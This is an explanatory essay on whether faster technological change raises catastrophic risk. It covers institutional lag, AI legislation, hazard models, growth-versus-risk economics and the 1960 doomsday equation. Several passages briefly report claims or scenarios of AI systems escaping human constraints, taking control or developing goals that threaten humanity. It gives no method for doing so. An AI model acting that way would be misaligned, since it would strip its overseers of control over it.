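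Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do a mixture of good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He asks what would have happened if making a nuclear explosion had required only glass, metal and a source of electricity. Before physicists did the research, nobody could have known that it would be much harder than that.

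Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no one can reliably solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use a destructive technology. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and describes four ways a world could be vulnerable.

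| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Home biology kits that let anyone with basic training kill millions |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states can cause devastation and have reasons to do so | A weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each gain from an action that does a little harm, and the harm adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary use of fossil fuels would be ruinous |
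| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that sets off a reaction nobody foresaw |

The hypothesis doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Bostrom writes only that the capabilities will arrive "at some point", so a civilisation that developed technology slowly would still reach them eventually. Slowing down would help only if people used the extra time to protect themselves.

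Faster technological change does raise the risk if protection still takes as long to build. Suppose each major invention has a 1 per cent chance of being a black ball and the world needs 20 years to prepare for one. At one major invention a year, the chance of drawing a black ball before the world is ready is about 18 per cent. At ten a year, it is about 87 per cent. But if the faster pace also let people finish their preparations in two years, the chance would fall back to 18 per cent.

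Even a fast response would be too late for some inventions. Bostrom suggests, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, that a technology which suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people would call for constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps before anyone had invented it. The post questions whether this would help even if such a technology is possible. Such surveillance could also make a worldwide tyranny very hard to overthrow, so it might itself be an existential risk.

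### Why institutions lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material culture, such as tools and machines, usually changes first, and that the laws, customs and beliefs people use to manage it change later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870 American factories were full of fast machinery that injured workers, but the courts still applied liability rules from the age of small workshops. Most states didn't pass workers' compensation laws until after 1910.

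Ogburn later wrote that to prove a lag exists, someone must identify two things that used to fit together, show that one changed before the other or by more, and show that the two now fit less well. Many claims about AI and the law would fail this test, because no body of law ever fitted general-purpose AI. The test works better for particular rules, such as a cyberattack-reporting deadline that lawmakers set when attackers worked at human speed.

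The law eventually caught up with factory accidents. Many workers lost limbs or their lives because of the delay, but society survived and could correct its mistake. A cultural lag becomes a catastrophic risk only if the harm is so great or permanent that society has no later chance to correct it.

Alvin Toffler, a journalist, applied a similar idea to individuals. In *Future Shock* (1970) he described the stress and disorientation people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". He argued that the rate of change can matter more than its direction, and cited research in which people who had recently gone through many life changes, including welcome ones, were more likely to fall ill. Toffler warned of a mass breakdown in people's ability to adapt, which has not happened in more than fifty years of rapid change. Evidence about illness in individuals is also of little use for judging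 whether a ministry can write rules quickly.

Legal scholars call this difficulty the pacing problem. In 2011 Gary Marchant divided it into two parts: legislators write laws as if technology will stay as it is, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. A 1986 US law illustrates the first part. It let investigators read emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant, because storage was expensive and Congress assumed that anyone who left a message on a server that long had abandoned it. Within twenty years people were keeping their whole correspondence online.

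The record of Congress in 2026 fits the second part of the argument. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, and said that Congress must ensure that regulation "keeps pace" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). International bodies can be slower still. Qing Yuan writes that a global technical standard often takes years to negotiate, and describes flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments' incompatible rules for reporting such flaws delayed the response.

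However, institutions sometimes move quickly in a crisis. In 2020 American regulators authorised a Covid-19 vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, although new vaccines commonly took ten years or more. Some procedures still didn't speed up. The regulators' advisers held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice.

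The vaccine came quickly partly because researchers had studied related viruses for years and Congress had created the power to authorise medicines in an emergency long before the pandemic. Emergencies also make it politically possible for governments to act, but usually only after people have seen the harm. That is enough for a disaster that begins small and grows over months, but it would be little use against a catastrophe that came without warning.

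### Eighteen months and five doublings

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law on advanced AI, gives one measure of the delay. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate it above two rival bills but say its "biggest problem" is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

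An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could handle eight-hour tasks on the day the president signed the bill, the best model 18 months later would handle tasks of 256 hours, or more than six working weeks.

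More generally, if a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L months. The result is very sensitive to both numbers. With a doubling time of seven months, the same 18-month delay would produce only about a sixfold increase. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and an extra year for Congress to pass the bill, the increase would be more than 300-fold.

By this calculation, lawmakers who wrote detailed rules for the models of December 2026 would end up applying them to very different ones. The later models wouldn't necessarily be 32 times as dangerous, because a model might become dangerous when it acquires one particular skill, which could happen early in the 18 months or not at all. The trend might also slow down.

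In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, and officials could use the 18 months to write standards that take newer models into account. Jacobs says in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". It would also allow CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, to enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Most laws can close the gap only by shortening L, but this one could also lengthen D. Companies elsewhere might still carry on at the old pace.

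### Does a slow law leave danger ungoverned?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulators may fail even when they act promptly. Early in a technology's life, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

One of his cases was lead, which companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run better. By the time governments accepted that it was harming people's health, carmakers and refineries had built their products around it. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so in 2021.

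Faster change could make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because a technology may spread around the world before researchers have studied its effects. But it could also help. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a regulator can apply what it learns about one model to the next. Leaded petrol was not regularly replaced in this way. Other parts of AI are hard to reverse, such as data centres, businesses that have reorganised around the technology, and models that anyone can download, which no regulator can recall.

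Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies they could still correct easily if the choice proved wrong, rather than look to better forecasting for the answer. This advice is still useful when change is fast, but following it may mean giving up some of the benefits of moving quickly, which is hard for a company or country with competitors.

A law can also govern technology invented after the law was written. Fraud is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, covers every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including undiscovered ones. It therefore already banned the Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, although Novichoks weren't on its lists of chemicals that countries must declare. Member states added them in 2019.

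The ban arrived in time, but the system for checking compliance lagged. A similar gap may exist in AI. Parliament could keep the law from becoming outdated by requiring companies to keep their models under control, in words general enough to cover any future system. But companies would also need to know how to do it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

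### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers and contributes about as much as they do, research will speed up enormously, and the world will probably see a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort currently grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but the paper estimates that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people.

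They illustrate this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

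If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this, so they offer another comparison, in which technology changes as it did over the century but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This illustrates the second premise well, though it makes governments look a little more helpless than they are, because a government short of time can move more people onto its most urgent problems. It can't easily make one cabinet or one electorate reach a considered decision ten times faster, however.

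They don't expect all research to accelerate equally. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. This matters for the first premise because a weapon that someone can design and copy as software would arrive much sooner than one that needs years of physical testing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions that such a decade would bring. AI systems could take control from people, or a small group could use AI to seize power or make its own values permanent. New weapons could include engineered pathogens and drone swarms. Societies would have to decide how to treat digital beings that might deserve moral consideration, and who may claim resources in space. The other challenges are new competitive pressures,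 damage to people's ability to find out what is true, the use of sudden abundance, and problems that nobody has thought of yet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that superintelligent AI, if it does what people want, could solve some of these problems but not all, because others will arrive before it does. A weaker AI might help someone make a pathogen before a stronger one is available to help stop it. Some opportunities will also disappear. For instance, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but once the winner is clear, it would have little reason to sign. Early decisions set precedents, and some reforms take years to have any effect. What people do now may even determine when superintelligent help arrives, how good it is and who is allowed to use it.

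Much of this reasoning would also hold if progress were slower. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach before anyone has won, whether the contest lasts five years or fifty. Faster progress mainly leaves less time to act, which makes putting a problem off more harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing that accelerated progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Whether total risk rises is a separate question that depends on how growth and protection interact.

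The most direct challenge to the fourth premise is that AI could make governance faster too. Qing Yuan wants governments to use AI to identify risks, trace software flaws and detect deepfakes, so that they can handle problems sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools for negotiation and policy advice now, so that people already trust these tools when decisions become urgent.

These tools would speed up some parts of government more than others. An AI system can read ten thousand responses to a public consultation in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a legal notice period or make rival states trust each other. Attackers also don't have to go through a procurement process before adopting a new model. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI in government in advance. The gap may narrow if governments follow that advice, but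 this would take deliberate action, so the premise that the gap doesn't close by itself would still be true.

### How governments now state the worry

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected. This was an exaggeration, since Elon Musk had predicted human-level AI by 2025. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham also said the world might be approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He based his warning on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, who know their own research best but also have products to sell.

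Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, telling the public about risks, letting independent experts check developers' work and making sure AI does good. A year is quick for an international agreement, but on METR's trend, time horizons would grow tenfold in that time.

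His government's response to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows how the lag arises. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI. The government already had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After the attack, it promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should also cover government services.

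Qing Yuan's essay, published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, comes close to stating the whole four-premise argument. Qing Yuan argues that AI's ability to improve itself keeps changing what must be governed, that negotiations are too slow to keep up, and that governments often respond to a risk only after it has spread widely. Qing Yuan also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* repeated that warning on 27 November in a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

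It is unclear how much this reveals about Chinese policy. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also have a looser meaning, such as a burst of intelligence. The essay also serves other Chinese interests, since it blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust needed for cooperation.

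Qing Yuan recommends that rival powers begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there, because they are unlikely to reach a broad agreement soon. The essay doesn't call for AI development to slow down. Its approach may be the only realistic way to start, but it leaves the most dangerous capabilities until last.

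## Whether faster change raises or lowers total risk

Faster technological change can make each year more dangerous and still lower the total risk, because the dangerous period ends sooner. Anyone who argues that speed leads to catastrophe therefore has to show that the extra risk per year outweighs the risk avoided by having fewer dangerous years.

### Risk per year and total risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of surviving the period is exp(−H), so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1 per cent monthly hazard that lasts a year. H is then 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe is about 11 per cent.

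Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous period that begins when certain technologies appear and ends when reliable protection against them exists. At the original pace of development, the period lasts 200 years and the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The table shows what happens if technology, including the protection, develops four times faster.

| Speed | Yearly risk | Years | Total risk |
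|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 200 | 18% |
| Four times faster, yearly risk unchanged | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |
| Four times faster, yearly risk rises in proportion to speed | 0.4% | 50 | 18% |
| Four times faster, yearly risk rises with the square of speed | 1.6% | 50 | 55% |

More generally, if development goes v times faster and yearly risk rises by a factor of v^p, the cumulative hazard changes by a factor of v^(p−1). Speed raises total risk only if p is greater than 1, that is, if yearly risk rises more than proportionally with speed. Even when the total stays at 18 per cent, people alive today are worse off, because they face an 18 per cent risk within 50 years instead of about 5 per cent.

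The pacing problem gives a reason to expect p to exceed 1. Suppose 12 risky products appear each year and a regulator has enough staff to examine 10, so 2 go unexamined. If development speeds up fourfold and the staff doesn't grow, 48 products appear each year and 38 go unexamined, which is 19 times as many. Another fourfold increase would raise the number from 38 to 182, which is less than five times as many. Extra speed therefore causes the largest proportional rise in unexamined products around the point where the regulator first falls behind.

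### The risk of waiting and the risk of moving

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which he called step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend exposed to it. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely a large one is to hit. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligent machine, and depends on how well people handle that change.

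Faster change lowers the total if the risk is purely a state risk, as in the second row of the table, where the total falls to 5 per cent. If each step forward carries a fixed transition risk however quickly it follows the last, speed does not change the total, as in the third row.

In reality both state risk and transition risk are present, so total risk may be lowest at some intermediate speed. Suppose that state risk makes up 0.08 percentage points of the original yearly risk, and that transition risk makes up the other 0.02 and rises with the square of speed. Doubling the speed then lowers the total risk from 18 to 15 per cent. Quadrupling the original speed returns it to 18 per cent, and either halving the original speed or multiplying it by eight raises it to 29 per cent.

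Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. They find that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes their work to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. But a positive rate could be lower than today's, so the newsletter's conclusion follows only if technology is now growing more slowly than the risk-minimising rate.

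According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of creating it, so he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. Someone who considers nuclear war or engineered pandemics more likely than he did would have more reason to hurry.

### Why a richer world might be safer

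*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, contains the most developed argument for speed. It begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology never makes the world safe enough, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and speed can't make it more likely. Otherwise, faster progress brings safety sooner. Stopping is the worst choice because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

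This model gives no reason to expect a safe future, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a society that can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

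Two assumptions are essential to the model. The first is that society could always reduce the hazard by keeping consumption constant and putting all further economic gains into safety. The second is that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more, is greater than 1. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. If γ is 1 or less, humanity has no chance of surviving indefinitely in this model.

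In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall in roughly 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. These figures aren't a forecast, because they chose some of the inputs to make the illustration clear. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is valuable when the whole future is at stake, but a small increase in transition risk could cancel it.

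For transition risk without any safety policy, they derive the same rule as in the table: acceleration raises the total only if p is greater than 1. A society that responds well to danger can tolerate a higher p. If γ is 2 and halving consumption would cut the hazard by three-quarters, p would have to exceed 3 for acceleration to raise the total. This result is for brief accelerations in a society that already spends on safety. If it held for the whole 50-year crossing, the total in the last row of the table would be about 12 per cent instead of 55. They admit that their formula underestimates the cost of guarding against several risks at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

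### Do richer societies buy enough safety?

There is some evidence that societies buy more safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in alternative energy research. But health care mostly benefits the patient, whereas protection against extinction benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing towards it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argues in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that each government therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others.

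The world seems to spend too little on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that it spent about $100 million specifically on this in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this a great underestimate of the true effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and work with several purposes. Even so, spending is far below the level that the economist Charles Jones calculated in 2025. Leigh reports that, in Jones's calculation, even people who cared nothing for future generations should spend more than 8 per cent of GDP on reducing the existential risk from AI.

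Wealth also does little to end rivalry. In a discussion of the 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader replied that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however much their people consume. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that an early version of the model linked risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism.

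Their case for speed also requires protection to speed up along with everything else. In their example of what can happen otherwise, technology makes the world more dangerous while protection improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and, after t centuries, technology has multiplied it by (1 + t)^k while protection has divided it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is 18 per cent. If technology advances faster and k is 1.5, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

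This second case is close to a disruptive singularity, in which institutions can't adapt faster when technology speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing down reduces total risk only if there is a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. People who expect a disruptive singularity predict such a failure.

AI could create a growing gap between capabilities and safety if it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. However, the gap doesn't always grow when institutions are slow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a company may have to delay a release until further controls are ready. A rule that every model must pass a test before it goes on sale still works when the testers are slow,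 as long as everyone obeys it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

A society might knowingly accept a higher risk of extinction in return for wealth or longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones calculates how much risk would be worth taking. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent each year it is used but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He admits he made up the risk figures.

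Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1 per cent chance of losing everything costs them the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain from the AI, so they should use it. If the risk were 2 per cent, the cost would be 12 per cent and they should shut it down at once.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, until the gamble is no longer worthwhile. If γ is 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent.

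Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the risk comes when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| What the AI provides | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

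Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because satisfaction then has an upper limit. Longer life makes much more difference. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the risk of dying.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because many future generations would live longer. Few people would accept that risk, and one reason may be an assumption that Jones questions. He treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although survivors of the latter could rebuild.

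These results concern how much danger to accept, and they don't show that going faster is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Jones in effect sets p at 1, so what matters is how far people develop the technology, not how quickly. Jones also leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait until the risk has fallen. The corrected version of Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, finds that a pause is the best choice for some inputs. Houlden reported the error in the original code in August 2025.

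In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar case for accepting danger for the sake of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine. Even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting if success would save them. According to the longer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a post introducing the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. His change of emphasis since 2014 therefore doesn't mean he now thinks speed makes extinction less likely.

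### What a slowdown would have to achieve

Gan models the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. In his scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a company merely spread the same progress over more months, total risk would rise, because the state risk would last longer and the transition risk would stay the same.

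The delay helps only if the company uses it for safety research. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to follow that path, instead of half, and can use many of the others for more safety research. One version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

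However, nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan wants a plan that keeps the monthly hazard below roughly 1 per cent and delays development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. To meet the hazard limit, the company has to make its final model about 57 times safer. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can satisfy both conditions. Gan's timing also differs from Bostrom's. A late pause may allow better research, since scientists have stronger models to study, but it doesn't reduce the dangers that came before it.

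A slowdown could also ease Collingridge's dilemma. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) suggests that if a technology expands slowly, people have time to discover its harms while those harms are still easier to reduce.

Some supporters of slower growth want to change the economy's purpose. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent machines that serve markets perfectly. In this scenario, firms that keep more of their earnings outgrow the rest, and competition eventually drives wages and payments to shareholders towards zero, so even the rich lose out. If Pueyo is right, developing the same machines more slowly under the same economic rules would only postpone the harm.

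### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development is the proposal to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Its supporters don't have to choose one speed for all technology. For example, people face less danger if a vaccine that works against many viruses arrives before the tools for designing new viruses than if it arrives after them.

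The proposal could work even if nobody can prevent an invention forever. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. He adds that the consequences may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

The main difficulty is telling protective and dangerous technologies apart in advance. In an experiment published in 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Software that finds security flaws is useful to attackers as well as to the engineers who repair the flaws. Which group benefits more may depend on how quickly the owners of the flawed software install the repairs.

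*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes spreading dual-use technologies that favour defenders and restricting those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It warns that attackers often have the advantage. For example, a cure for an engineered pathogen takes longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread, and some critical infrastructure runs for years on software with known flaws. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology alone, because it would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

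Even a purely defensive invention can be dangerous. If one country were about to complete a perfect shield against nuclear missiles, a rival might attack while its own missiles could still get through. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a related danger, in which a leading military power strikes first because it expects others to develop defences that would end its advantage.

But governments can do some good without classifying every invention correctly. Wastewater monitoring and better protective masks would help in almost any pandemic and be of very little use to an attacker. General-purpose technologies such as AI are harder to handle because the same model can design both a vaccine and a pathogen. Governments may have to control who can use particular abilities of these technologies, since they can't speed up the vaccine work without also improving the tool that designs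 the pathogen.

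## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Speed can be a danger only if change gets much faster. Some researchers have tried to find out whether it will by fitting a curve to past growth and extending it. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a specific date. The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, has passed.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* with that date as its title. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any estimate that seemed to be copied from another, and found the formula that fitted the rest best:

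N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, N nearly equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, so the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. (The article says a doubling takes 0.445 of the remaining time, but its equations give 0.50.) Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

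Von Foerster and colleagues were confident in the forecast partly because it reached only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That percentage measures time, and the forecast extrapolates growth much further. The formula has population doubling about five times between the year 0 and 1960, and then an unlimited number of times in the next 67 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink along with the time left before doomsday. Charlemagne and Elizabeth would each have been wrong by about a quarter of the remaining time, and Napoleon by about a seventh, which is roughly the accuracy that von Foerster and colleagues claimed for their own prediction.

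### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. They said that a large enough coalition of people acts as a single player in a game against nature, and that it does better the more members it has.

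The economist Michael Kremer turned this suggestion into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size. An idea takes the same work to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, so if the population doubles, technology improves twice as fast. He also assumes, following Malthus, that whenever technology improves, the population grows until people are back at subsistence.

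With land fixed, Kremer writes output as A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land. To bring income back to subsistence after technology improves by 1 per cent, population has to grow by 1/(1 − α) per cent. If α is two-thirds, population has to grow by 3 per cent. Since technology grows at a rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person, population grows at g·p/(1 − α). This rate is proportional to the population, so growth is hyperbolic.

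Kremer's table roughly fits this. Between 1700 and 1960 the population rose fivefold and its growth rate sixfold, from 0.33 to 2 per cent a year. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as Australia and Tasmania after rising seas separated them, and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve is, because many things could make a curve bend upwards.

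The model doesn't predict that the most populous country will be the richest. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, as Kremer points out, but it can use inventions from everywhere.

### A joke with a serious purpose

The fitted constant, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, which allowed von Foerster to put doomsday on his birthday, Friday 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen pointed to the margin of error in the article, five and a half years either way.

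Even if doomsday were due in spring 2032, the latest date the forecast allows, the formula would put today's population at about 33 billion. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), which calls the forecast "dead wrong".

But the line under the title of the 1960 article makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to provoke an argument about population control. They agreed with the optimists that technology would continue to feed everyone, and predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level, as a thermostat does with temperature. It would have to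 cut the average family to just over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. The suggestions they mentioned included heavy taxes on larger families and, less seriously, sending people into space without a permit to come back.

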